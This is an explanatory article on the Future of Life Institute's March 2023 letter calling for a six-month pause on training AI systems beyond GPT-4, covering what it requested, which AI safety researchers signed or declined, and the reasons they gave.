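# Which AI safety researchers signed the March 2023 pause letter, which declined, and why

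## What the letter asked for and what a signature meant

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (the "pause letter"), dated 22 March 2023, is an open letter to the laboratories that build the largest artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It mainly asked them all to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. More than 30,000 people signed, including researchers who study how advanced AI could go catastrophically wrong. Other researchers in the same small field, with much the same fears, publicly declined to sign.

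### FLI, GPT-4 and the companies that could go further

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that works on large-scale dangers from technology, including AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Its president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. In a statement to the US Senate, Tegmark said FLI had worked since 2014 on policy research, advocacy, grant-making and education. In 2017 FLI coordinated the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of guidelines for governing AI, which the pause letter cites in its first paragraph.

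GPT-4 is a large language model. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a document, and it accepts images as well as text, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, reports that the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while the previous model, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI also conceded that GPT-4 was less capable than people in many real situations. *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)*, a database entry from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, gives the release date as 14 March 2023, eight days before the date on the letter.

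Very few companies could have trained a larger model than GPT-4. Model size in this sense is usually measured by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, and GPT-4 is the first model above 10²⁵ operations in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. OpenAI withheld the true figure, citing competition and safety (Gizmodo, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says There's No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*), so outsiders had to estimate it. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a policy paper from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), reproduced an estimate that GPT-4 had taken about 700% more compute than the next-largest model, or roughly eight times as much. Training runs of that size needed thousands of specialised chips working for months. In March 2023 the companies in a position to try, known in the field as frontier laboratories, were chiefly OpenAI, Google, DeepMind (owned by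 Google's parent company) and Anthropic, a start-up founded by former OpenAI researchers.

Most of the researchers who argued over the letter work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Many of them regard failure to solve it as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of human control over the future. The letter mentions both ideas only briefly. The word "aligned" occurs once in the main text, in a list of eight desirable qualities. Existential risk appears in two questions, which ask whether to build nonhuman minds that might replace us and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". Three weeks later, FLI was blunter in a footnote to the policy paper, citing a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI experts, nearly half of whom gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction or a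 similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity.

### The requests, in order

The letter first objected that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could understand or reliably control. It said developers should build powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable, with more confidence required for systems with larger possible effects. It quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced projects to limit the growth of compute, and replied, "That point is now."

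FLI then called on every AI laboratory to stop training models "more powerful than GPT-4". The pause was to begin immediately and last at least six months. In the policy paper, FLI later said it had asked for a pause until the laboratories had protocols to ensure that their systems were safe. On that reading, the pause would end when that condition was met, with six months as the earliest date. People deciding whether to sign in March had only the original wording to go on.

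The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". Including everyone matters because a laboratory that stops alone falls behind the others. FLI believed that the companies would themselves like a pause but kept going because of competitive pressure, which a public commitment by all of them would relieve. The drafters did not explain how the pause would be verified or what "more powerful" meant. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune noted the lack of a definition on the day the news broke, in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023).

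The letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. It did not specify which governments, under what law or by what date.

The letter next asked laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to jointly write safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols was meant to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a demanding standard borrowed from criminal trials. The supporting footnote cited a milder standard from the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, under which AI systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". The letter also called for research to shift towards making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust.

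Last came regulation. AI developers should work with policymakers to speed up the following, at a minimum:

- new regulatory authorities for AI
- oversight of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking and other ways to tell synthetic material from real and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
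- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

Kahn read this as a call for governments to use the six-month window, but the text addressed developers and set no deadline for the work, which was to go on "in parallel".

### What FLI did not ask for

FLI asked only for a step back from the race to ever-larger models, and the drafters wrote that they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general". They did not ask anyone to withdraw GPT-4 or ChatGPT, so a laboratory could have complied in full while still selling GPT-4, improving it and connecting it to other software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained about this in April. Gizmodo quoted him as saying that OpenAI was doing other things "on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues and that the drafters had left out. He had an obvious interest in finding fault with the letter, but he was right that its text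 did not cover such work.

The letter also did not call for a permanent ban or set a numerical limit on compute. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) came closest to setting one in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which it posted on 31 March and said it would keep updating. The FAQs called total training computation a good proxy for a model's power and suggested that a pause "could, for example" cover training runs above some threshold, but did not specify the threshold.

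In the FAQ, FLI also wrote that its request concerned "a very small pool of actors", that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". As a precedent, it cited the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where scientists who had halted certain genetic experiments agreed on rules for resuming them.

*Policymaking in the Pause*, dated 12 April and revised a week later, is FLI's advice to governments, meant to be useful "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call". Its seven recommendations cover nearly all the letter's regulatory requests, except the one for institutions to deal with economic and political disruption, and are much more specific. It recommends that governments make access to large amounts of computing power conditional on a full risk assessment, and that chip sellers and cloud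 companies check who their customers are. It also calls for chip firmware that can alert regulators to unauthorised training runs, and for independent auditors to certify high-risk systems before release. Developers of general-purpose AI would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence.

### Two versions and a confused week

The letter is dated 22 March, but the public first saw it several days later. FLI had sent out the text under embargo, and someone shared it on social media too early. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* gives the day of publication as Tuesday, which was 28 March. Zach Stein-Perlman's *FLI open letter* (2023), a discussion forum post linking to the letter, is time-stamped 04:04 on 29 March. Most of the press coverage came on the 29th, as did a press conference with Tegmark and the computer scientist Yoshua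 Bengio, one of the best-known signers. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) still counts the six months from the official date, so they end on 22 September.

The letter's text changed that week. WIRED's report, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, quoted the central sentence with an extra parenthesis, which said the pause would cover systems more powerful than GPT-4 "(including the currently-being-trained GPT-5)". An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company was not training GPT-5. Late on 29 March, WIRED added a note that an earlier draft of the letter had contained an error and that the story now reflected the final version. The parenthesis does not appear in the current text of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) or in its PDF edition from 5 May.

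Altman brought up the error again at an MIT event in mid-April. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said of training GPT-5, and he called the letter "sort of silly" in that respect. Deleting the false claim about OpenAI did not change what the letter asked for, since the pause would have covered a GPT-5 more powerful than GPT-4 either way. Some early signers may have signed the draft that contained the claim, but there is no public record of who saw which version.

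No general pause followed. On 30 May 2023 the Future of Life Institute (2023) saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a threshold GPT-4 was the first to pass.

### What a signature meant

People signed as individuals. In the May PDF, FLI printed a sample of the most prominent signers, with employers and job titles to identify them, such as "Victoria Krakovna, DeepMind, Research Scientist, co-founder of Future of Life Institute". Krakovna and Bengio did not sign on behalf of their employers, DeepMind and the University of Montreal. One engineer at a large technology company told WIRED that he had signed, but asked not to be named because his employer had not authorised him to speak to the press.

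Very few signers helped write the letter. According to FLI's FAQ, its staff wrote it in consultation with AI experts such as Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, and with the heads of several AI non-profits. Everyone else first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign. They could only accept or reject the text as written, and several signed with reservations. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told WIRED that he did not agree with everything in the letter and was not personally worried about existential dangers, but he wanted time to learn how people use and misuse one model before companies raced to build the next. Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI, signed and then tweeted that he did not think a six-month pause was "the best idea". FLI accepted such disagreement, saying, "Not all our signatories agree with us a hundred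 percent – that's OK."

A signature is reasonable evidence that the person thought the letter, on balance, worth supporting. It does not establish that they believed in existential risk, or even that they saw merit in a pause of six months; for anything that specific, one needs the person's own words. People who signed in March were also not endorsing the policy paper, which did not yet exist.

Even Tegmark, one of the letter's organisers, told Reed Albergotti of Semafor in September 2023 that he was "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause" (*Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*). His main aim, he said, had been to make people feel safe talking about whether to slow down. He said this after six months without a pause, when it was convenient to have believed it, but it fits the earlier FAQ, where FLI wrote of channelling "political will".

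A signer is a person whose signature is confirmed by FLI's list or their own statement. Confirmation matters because pranksters got false names onto the list in the first days. A decliner is a person who said publicly that they would not sign. The clearest example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about existential risk from AI for many years. He wrote in TIME on 29 March that he "refrained from signing" because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. Ken Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University falls in between, since he signed and asked FLI to remove his name a day later.

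Everyone else is a non-signer, a group that may include most of the AI safety researchers missing from the list. Their silence is very weak evidence of anything, because a non-signer may have opposed the pause, disliked one paragraph, worried about an employer's reaction, or never opened the email.

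## Who in AI safety signed and who did not

Among the safety researchers whose position in March 2023 is clear, signers outnumber decliners by at least two to one. This ratio doesn't reliably measure opinion across the field, because signatures were published automatically, while refusals became public only if people announced them. Some of the most influential people in AI safety neither signed nor announced a refusal.

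It is also unclear who turned down an invitation, because there is no public list of the people FLI approached. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper on early signers written for an MIT course, says that FLI personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures in the weeks before publishing the letter.

### How good the evidence is

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counts 31,810 signatures. The easiest way to look for a particular early signatory is *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), an unofficial copy that a blog posted in March 2023, with more than 1,300 entries and job titles. The copy is not reliable proof that someone signed. It lists the chief executive of Getty Images twice and attaches a retired US senator's biography to another man's name as well as his own. Ken Holstein is still listed, although he asked FLI to remove him. The copy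 also omits anyone who signed later, so a missing name is very weak evidence that the person did not sign.

Names near the top of the list are more reliable, because the Future of Life Institute (2023) said in its FAQ that all the signatories there were genuine. It did not say how far down "the top" went. EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, a second copy, has the same safety researchers in its opening entries.

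Below, "signed" means that FLI, the person, their institution or a writer at the time reported the signature. "Listed" means that the evidence comes mainly from the unofficial copies. Most of the listed people probably did sign.

### Signers

Bengio signed the letter. Mila, the Montreal AI institute he founded, announced it in a notice titled *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Six months after the letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published statements from prominent signatories, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to found FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Tegmark, FLI's president, also signed, and Struckman and Kupiec mention his signature in passing.

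Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, explained on BBC radio why he had signed, according to CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments*. In the forum discussion that Stein-Perlman started, Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who writes about AI risk, and Will Aldred, an analyst at the forecasting site Metaculus, said they had also signed.

For several others, the best evidence is *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, a roundup of reactions by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz reports that Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), signed because he saw the letter as a step in the right direction, and that Connor Leahy, chief executive of the safety start-up Conjecture, signed without agreeing with every line. Kahn also names Leahy as a signatory, and Soares is entry 324 on the unofficial copy.

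Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind is listed as a signatory in FLI's own PDF of the letter. The evidence for her colleagues Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar is less direct. Both copies of the signatory list place them near the top, and The Decoder reported at the time that three DeepMind researchers had signed. These three sources agree, though all of them ultimately derive from FLI's web page.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who wrote one of the early papers on why AI systems might seek power, is entry 27, directly below a run of names that appear in both copies. David Krueger is entry 139. His entry gives his post at Cambridge, and several of his doctoral students are also listed, which makes a prank unlikely. The evidence is weakest for Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, whose entry reads only "Professor". He has argued for years that advanced AI may be impossible to control,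 so signing would fit his views.

### Decliners, and critics who never said they declined

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, said in print that he refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, wrote publicly that he was not signing and did not judge those who did. He feared that a pause on large training runs would push effort into research on better methods.

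Ben Pace, who helps run the discussion forum LessWrong, wrote that he disagreed with the letter's recommendation and so should not sign. One reason was that he doubted anyone could write adequate safety protocols in six months. When another reader pointed out that the proposed pause was for "at least" six months, Pace conceded the point, raised a different worry about government involvement, and said he would sleep on it. He counts as a decliner because of his first answer, and he does not seem to have announced any later change of mind.

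According to a second-hand account by thezvi, Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, was "not signing for several reasons", chiefly because she did not expect language models to lead to human-level AI.

The economist Robin Hanson and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, are often counted among those who refused to sign, but they fit that description less well. In the same roundup, Hanson "votes no" on the proposal and sees little near-term risk. It would be odd for him to have signed, but he does not quite say that he declined. Aschenbrenner criticised the letter, worrying that an early alarm would make later ones less credible, but thezvi does not say that he refused to sign it.

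Other critics are even harder to classify, because criticizing the letter does not by itself mean they declined to sign it. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch, published a detailed critique. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, asked why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years. Daniel Eth, who works on AI governance, thought the petition was a mistake as executed but did not seem to oppose it once it existed.

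Praise for the letter also doesn't show that someone signed it. thezvi was "positive about the letter" and happy that others were signing, but he never says in the roundup that he signed.

### People with no answer on record

Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI development, was leaning towards signing when thezvi wrote. She had drafted a point-by-point reply to Barnett's critique. Her name is not among the first 1,340 entries of the unofficial copy, though two of her colleagues are. She may well have signed afterwards, but only a statement from her or an entry on FLI's full list would settle whether she did.

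Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, is not among the early entries in the copy, which is similarly puzzling. Those entries include Nick Hay, his co-founder at the company Encultured AI, and the executive director of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which Critch also founded.

The letter's footnotes cite papers by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI. These citations are not evidence that either man supported the letter, because FLI did not need their consent to cite them. Neither man's position on signing is publicly known.

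Nor has any statement about signing from four other prominent people:

- Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center (ARC)
- Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work
- Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI
- Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit alignment laboratory

### Geoffrey Hinton did not sign

Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, did not sign the letter, though later summaries sometimes list him among the signers. On 30 May 2023 Fortune (2023) counted him among the leading figures who "sat out the previous open letter". A June article in Fortune (2023) named him and Bill Gates among the letter's critics. Hinton still worked at Google when the letter came out.

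Hinton is easily mistaken for a signatory of the March letter because he signed two later appeals. The first was the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from May 2023 that called for treating extinction from AI as a global priority. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported his signature and noted that the March letter had gone "significantly further" by asking for a pause. The second was an October 2025 statement from FLI, covered in SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). Bengio signed all three documents. People who remember both names on an FLI statement about halting AI are probably thinking of the 2025 one.

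### The roll

"Unrecorded" in this table means that neither a signature nor a refusal has come to light. Workplaces are those of March 2023.

| Person | Workplace | Position | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Universities* | | | |
| Yoshua Bengio | Montreal, Mila | Signed | Mila; Future of Life Institute |
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley | Signed | Future of Life Institute |
| Max Tegmark | MIT, FLI | Signed | Struckman and Kupiec |
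| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Cambridge, CSER | Signed | BBC interview, via CSER |
| Geoffrey Miller | New Mexico | Signed | Own comment under Stein-Perlman |
| David Krueger | Cambridge | Listed | *List of Signatories in the Letter* |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Louisville | Listed | *List of Signatories in the Letter* |
| Andrew Critch | Berkeley | Unrecorded | None |
| Robin Hanson | George Mason | Opposed; refusal not explicit | thezvi |
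| *Safety non-profits and related groups* | | | |
| Jaan Tallinn | FLI, CSER | Signed | Own statement, via Future of Life Institute |
| Nate Soares | MIRI | Signed | thezvi |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI | Declined | Own article in TIME |
| Ben Pace | LessWrong | Declined, provisionally | Own public comments |
| Katja Grace | AI Impacts | Leaning towards signing; outcome unrecorded | thezvi |
| Dan Hendrycks | Center for AI Safety | Unrecorded | None |
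| Paul Christiano | ARC | Unrecorded | None |
| Buck Shlegeris | Redwood Research | Unrecorded | None |
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy | Unrecorded | None |
| *Frontier laboratories* | | | |
| Victoria Krakovna | DeepMind | Signed | FLI's PDF edition |
| Zachary Kenton | DeepMind | Listed | Both copies; fits The Decoder |
| Ramana Kumar | DeepMind | Listed | Both copies; fits The Decoder |
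| Geoffrey Hinton | Google | Did not sign | Fortune |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | Unrecorded | None |
| Richard Ngo | OpenAI | Unrecorded | None |
| *Independent and other* | | | |
| Connor Leahy | Conjecture | Signed | Kahn; thezvi |
| Steve Omohundro | Beneficial AI Research | Listed | *List of Signatories in the Letter* |
| Steven Byrnes | Astera Institute | Declined | Own public post |
| Jessica Taylor | Independent | Declined | Reported by thezvi |
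| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Independent | Critical; refusal not stated | thezvi |

### The pattern by organisation

MIRI, Conjecture, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Center for AI Safety, ARC and Redwood Research have no known official positions on the letter. Their leaders' responses varied.

Soares and Yudkowsky, MIRI's two best-known figures, held almost the same view of the danger. Soares signed, though he preferred Yudkowsky's more drastic article in TIME. Yudkowsky declined but said he was glad others were signing. Both thought the letter was a step in the right direction but fell far short of what was needed, so counting them as one vote for a pause and one against would be misleading. Brian Atkins, another MIRI co-founder, is also on the unofficial copy.

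Conjecture came closest to supporting the letter as an organisation. The copy lists three employees besides Leahy, including the company's head of strategy and governance. Russell, who founded the Berkeley research centre CHAI, signed, and its executive director, Mark Nitzberg, is listed.

None of the first 1,340 entries lists any of the other three organisations, the Center for AI Safety, ARC and Redwood Research, as an employer. ARC had recently tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before OpenAI released it, so its staff knew the system better than most signers did. It is not known whether that affected anyone's decision. In May, the Center for AI Safety organised the sort of appeal it preferred, a statement of 22 words by Fortune's count that did not mention a pause. That choice does not show that Hendrycks refused to sign the March letter.

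Smaller groups were often divided. AI Impacts' director, Richard Korzekwa, is listed on the copy, while its founder was still undecided. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, is also listed, but Barnett, who worked for him, wrote one of the most discussed critiques. At LessWrong, Pace held back from signing, but the copy lists James Babcock, a software engineer, with the site as his employer, and thezvi places Babcock among the people in favour. CSER looks more united, with Shahar Avin and John Burden listed along with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Three researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research group, are on the copy.

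The contrast is sharpest among the frontier labs. Three DeepMind safety researchers signed, but no one in the first 1,340 entries lists OpenAI or Anthropic as their current employer, even though both companies employed many people who worried about catastrophic risk. Some of their staff may have signed later or left their employer off the form, but if so, there were few enough for reporters to miss.

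No senior executive of these companies signed the March letter either, an absence the Los Angeles Times noted. Two months later, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the Center for AI Safety statement. They were willing to warn publicly about extinction in a statement that contained no specific demands on their companies.

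The letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories had signed by the next day. Leike, by then at Anthropic, signed, as did Amodei and several of Anthropic's other co-founders, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The request was much milder than FLI's because it would prepare for a slowdown without starting one. Leike's signature is good evidence of what he was willing to support in 2026, but his view of the pause letter in March 2023 remains unrecorded.

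## Why safety researchers signed

The safety researchers who explained why they signed gave four main reasons: a pause would itself make AI less dangerous, signing would make it respectable to worry about AI in public, asking for a pause would start to get laboratories used to coordinating, and outside pressure would give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. Only the first reason depended on laboratories actually stopping. Most signers combined several of these reasons, and some of the most prominent had little hope that a pause would happen.

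### Time for safeguards to catch up

Signers who wanted the pause itself had to believe that models more powerful than GPT-4 would be more dangerous, that safeguards would improve during the pause, and that enough companies would comply for the delay to matter.

Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, made the starkest case. He told Fox News in the week of the letter that the risk was human extinction and that larger models would be "even more powerful and harder to control". He wanted companies to stop their larger experiments and work on "reliable, bounded AI systems" instead. Conjecture describes its own work the same way, so he was recommending his company's approach. Asked whether this was the critical moment, he said that people can react to an exponential only "too early or too late". Something that keeps doubling looks small until shortly before it is overwhelming, so a timely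 response will always look premature.

Jaan Tallinn thought the pause should apply to training in particular because he feared that developers would soon train a model nobody could control. Chace reports in *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast* that Tallinn thinks of a language model as "summoned" when developers train it on vast amounts of data. They then "tame" it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training favours the kind they prefer. If he is right that developers may summon a model they can't tame, rules about releasing models come too late, because the training run is the dangerous step.

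Tallinn admitted he wanted a longer pause, perhaps an indefinite one. He hoped the US government would require all AI laboratories to register and then forbid any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 had exceeded that limit, so his rule would have been stricter than the letter and barred anyone from training another model with as much computation as GPT-4.

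Stuart Russell said in a podcast interview for the World Economic Forum that AI was moving very fast and governments very slowly, so there should be a pause on "the development and release of still more powerful models" while regulation caught up. FLI had asked only for a pause on training. Russell was not too concerned about GPT-4 itself escaping control, but he thought misuse was much more feasible. He said a model could read everything a person had posted online, write an article designed to weaken that person's support for Ukraine, and do the same for "a million people before lunch". In Business Today's *AI guru Prof Stuart Russell explains why he signed a letter* (2023), he also warned that deployed models might encourage people to harm themselves or others.

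Bengio (2023) described similar fears when he explained his signature on his blog in April. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he warned that malicious or careless people could use tools like GPT-4 and their descendants to do harm, such as manipulating public opinion or concentrating power in a few hands, and he called this both very dangerous and likely. He wrote that the letter did not claim GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity, and that calling it autonomous would be "technically wrong". He thought harmful autonomous systems were possible too and deserved study. But he distanced himself from "long-termism", which gives great weight to humanity's distant future, because he thought far-off risks were uncertain and harm to people alive today was much more tangible.

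The pause did not fit these worries well, because the harms that Russell and Bengio described in most detail could come from models already on sale, which it would not have restricted. Russell's "easy first step" was a ban on machines impersonating humans, which governments could have passed without stopping any training. He also said he was not yet ready to give policymakers a full list of rules, so it is hard to judge how much regulation would have caught up in six months.

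The signatories' case for stopping is better for GPT-4's successors. Russell called it "completely irresponsible" to build AI as intelligent as humans before anyone knows how to keep control of it, and compared this to generating nuclear power with uncontained explosions because nobody could get containment to work. He was also struck by how little the experts understood. When he asked the researcher Sébastien Bubeck whether GPT-4 had developed internal goals of its own, the answer was "We have no idea" (quoted in Struckman and Kupiec). Russell argued in the Guardian on 2 April that governments must step in if companies refused to see the risks. His research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarised that article in *AI has much to offer humanity* (2023).

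The letter called on laboratories to pause first and write safety protocols during the pause. By September, Max Tegmark had reversed that order, saying, according to The Decoder, that agreeing on safety standards "will naturally cause the pause". He gave Albergotti the example of drug approval, where a company that needs longer to show its product is safe has to wait longer to sell it. This arrangement wouldn't require rivals to trust one another, but it would require a regulator with the power to refuse approval, and Tegmark pointed out that the United States had no AI regulation.

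Geoffrey Miller disputed the claim that American companies could not risk stopping. In the forum discussion that Stein-Perlman started, he wrote that the American industry was probably years ahead of any other, and that its fear of China repeated an old mistake. He argued that the United States had been "the bad actor" when it built the atomic bomb for fear of Germany and the hydrogen bomb for fear of the Soviet Union, because neither country was close to having one.

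Miller also had a moral objection that applies regardless of who is ahead. He argued that American AI companies were imposing an existential risk on the 96% of the world's population who are not American, without their consent. When another commenter questioned his statement that companies have a legal duty to put quarterly profits before human survival, Miller conceded that he might be wrong and said instead that they tend to do so. His point about consent does not depend on that claim. If anything, it justifies more than the six-month pause the letter asked for, since the other 96% would not have consented after six months either.

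### Making it respectable to worry

Six months after the letter, Tegmark told Albergotti that there had been a huge amount of "pent up anxiety" about AI, which people would not voice for fear of being branded "Luddite scaremongers". The Future of Life Institute had made much the same point in its FAQ soon after publication, writing that the letter had given voice to "a huge undercurrent of concern".

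The idea is that people who privately fear AI keep quiet when they expect their colleagues to laugh at them. Once they see names like Bengio's and Russell's on a public appeal, they speak up too. Reporters and politicians then take notice, and regulation may follow. This can happen even if no laboratory stops. It depends on the worry already being common, the top signatories being respected, and a failed demand not discrediting the people who made it.

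Bengio's account fits this reasoning better than it fits any other. He wrote that he had signed "to alert the public" to the need to slow down, and that the debate had to start quickly because laws take time to pass. He thought the hope of persuading the technology giants was "slim", but that a society-wide discussion was still worth starting. He answered the charge of futility by comparing the effort to climate campaigning, which doesn't seem to be succeeding either but which he said people should not give up. Nate Soares signed in a similar spirit.

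Bengio also wrote, "I probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago". He attributed his change of mind to the unexpected speed of AI progress and the way commercial competition had changed companies' behaviour since ChatGPT, which suggests he had not been one of Tegmark's silent worriers. At FLI's press conference, which BetaKit covered, he, Tegmark and FLI's Emilia Javorsky all said the goal was to give companies, governments and the public time to understand AI and regulate it.

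Supporters on the forum were more open about tactics. Chris Leong thought the letter would widen the "Overton window", the range of ideas people can propose in public without seeming extreme. He thought complaints about the timing had some merit but pointed out that it is hard to get people to do the same thing twice. Greg Colbourn thought that even a much better letter would have been worse if published two months later, once the shock of GPT-4 had worn off. A commenter called MaxRa was warier because he expected political interest to grow as AI's economic effects became visible, and he did not want to use up reputation now on a proposal that might not be well thought through.

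Tristan Williams, who was also sympathetic, asked whether open letters with influential signatories work at all. He could not recall one that had caused significant national or global change. Colbourn, probably the keenest supporter in the discussion, replied that he would be interested to see data.

### Practice at agreeing to stop

Signers said much less about coordination. The full argument would be roughly that laboratories may one day have to stop together at short notice. To do so, they would need ways to negotiate and check an agreement, and those take time to build. An early attempt with modest stakes, such as a six-month pause, would therefore be useful even if the models of 2023 were harmless.

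Tallinn came closest to saying that a pause would give laboratories practice at coordinating. According to Chace, people inside FLI discussed at length whether to ask for six months or an indefinite pause. One argument for six months was that if the leading laboratories could not agree even to that, they would show that they were caught in an unhealthy and uncontrollable competition. This treats the request as a test of whether laboratories can coordinate, which is a little different from practice.

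After years of calling for debate, FLI had some reason to make a demand instead. According to the topic list for London Futurists' *The AI suicide race, with Jaan Tallinn*, people at first viewed a 2015 AI safety conference in Puerto Rico as a massive success, but it had little lasting impact.

The laboratories did not agree to pause, so the test came out the way Tallinn feared. That result does not tell anyone much, though.

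A company could refuse for reasons unrelated to a race, such as believing that its next model would be harmless or objecting that the letter never defined "more powerful". Companies could also learn from a failed attempt that they can ignore such requests without consequences.

Bengio pointed to the regulation of nuclear weapons after the Second World War and thought countries could reach a similar agreement on AI. Nuclear agreements are between governments, however, so a voluntary pause by a few companies would have been limited practice for reaching one. If the companies had learned to coordinate by themselves, the laboratory staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 would have had less reason to ask the government for help.

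### An excuse for cautious companies

Some signers believed that people inside the laboratories wanted to slow down but were prevented by competition. Bengio suspected that "many in these companies" were hoping for regulation that would level the playing field, because the less cautious companies had gained an advantage since ChatGPT. An open letter is much weaker than regulation, but it might help an executive defend a delay to investors or impatient colleagues. Peter Reiner, a professor in the psychiatry department at the University of British Columbia, told Struckman and Kupiec that the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". He thought companies had slowed down, but admitted that it was impossible to know.

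Tallinn knew the companies better than most signers. He was an early investor in DeepMind and led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. He said on the podcast that the leaders of the main labs, except for Yann LeCun at Meta, were somewhat sympathetic to FLI's arguments but did not say so in public.

He sounded more disillusioned in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (28 April 2023). He had invested in AI companies in the hope of steering them towards safety, and now said, "Plan A failed." He was disappointed that Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded had not signed, and complained of a "dissonance" between their private concern and their public avoidance of any steps to address it. If Tallinn read them correctly, this counts against the hope that the letter would give executives cover to pause, because those most likely to want that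 cover had not used it after a month.

Russell thought there might have been a partial pause. When his interviewer remarked that no moratorium had followed, he said this was "up for debate" and mentioned Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI would not be training GPT-5. But OpenAI said in the week the letter was published that it was not training GPT-5, so the letter is unlikely to have been the reason. Russell also said that Altman had essentially agreed with the letter, which was generous given Altman's complaints about it.

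Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive who signed, never expected the letter to make companies pause. He told Struckman and Kupiec that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver human-level AI would not let a group of researchers or ethicists stop them.

### What early signers told two MIT students

People who signed quietly may have had different reasons from the prominent signers who explained themselves in public. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec asked some of the signatories for theirs. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find, along with nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, because they thought an email from another MIT address would get through. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They spoke to 21 people and collected the other answers in writing, mostly through online forms that asked why people had signed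 and whether they thought a moratorium was necessary or likely.

Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several doubted that it was the right step. Perilli did not believe that anyone who signed had expected a pause. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

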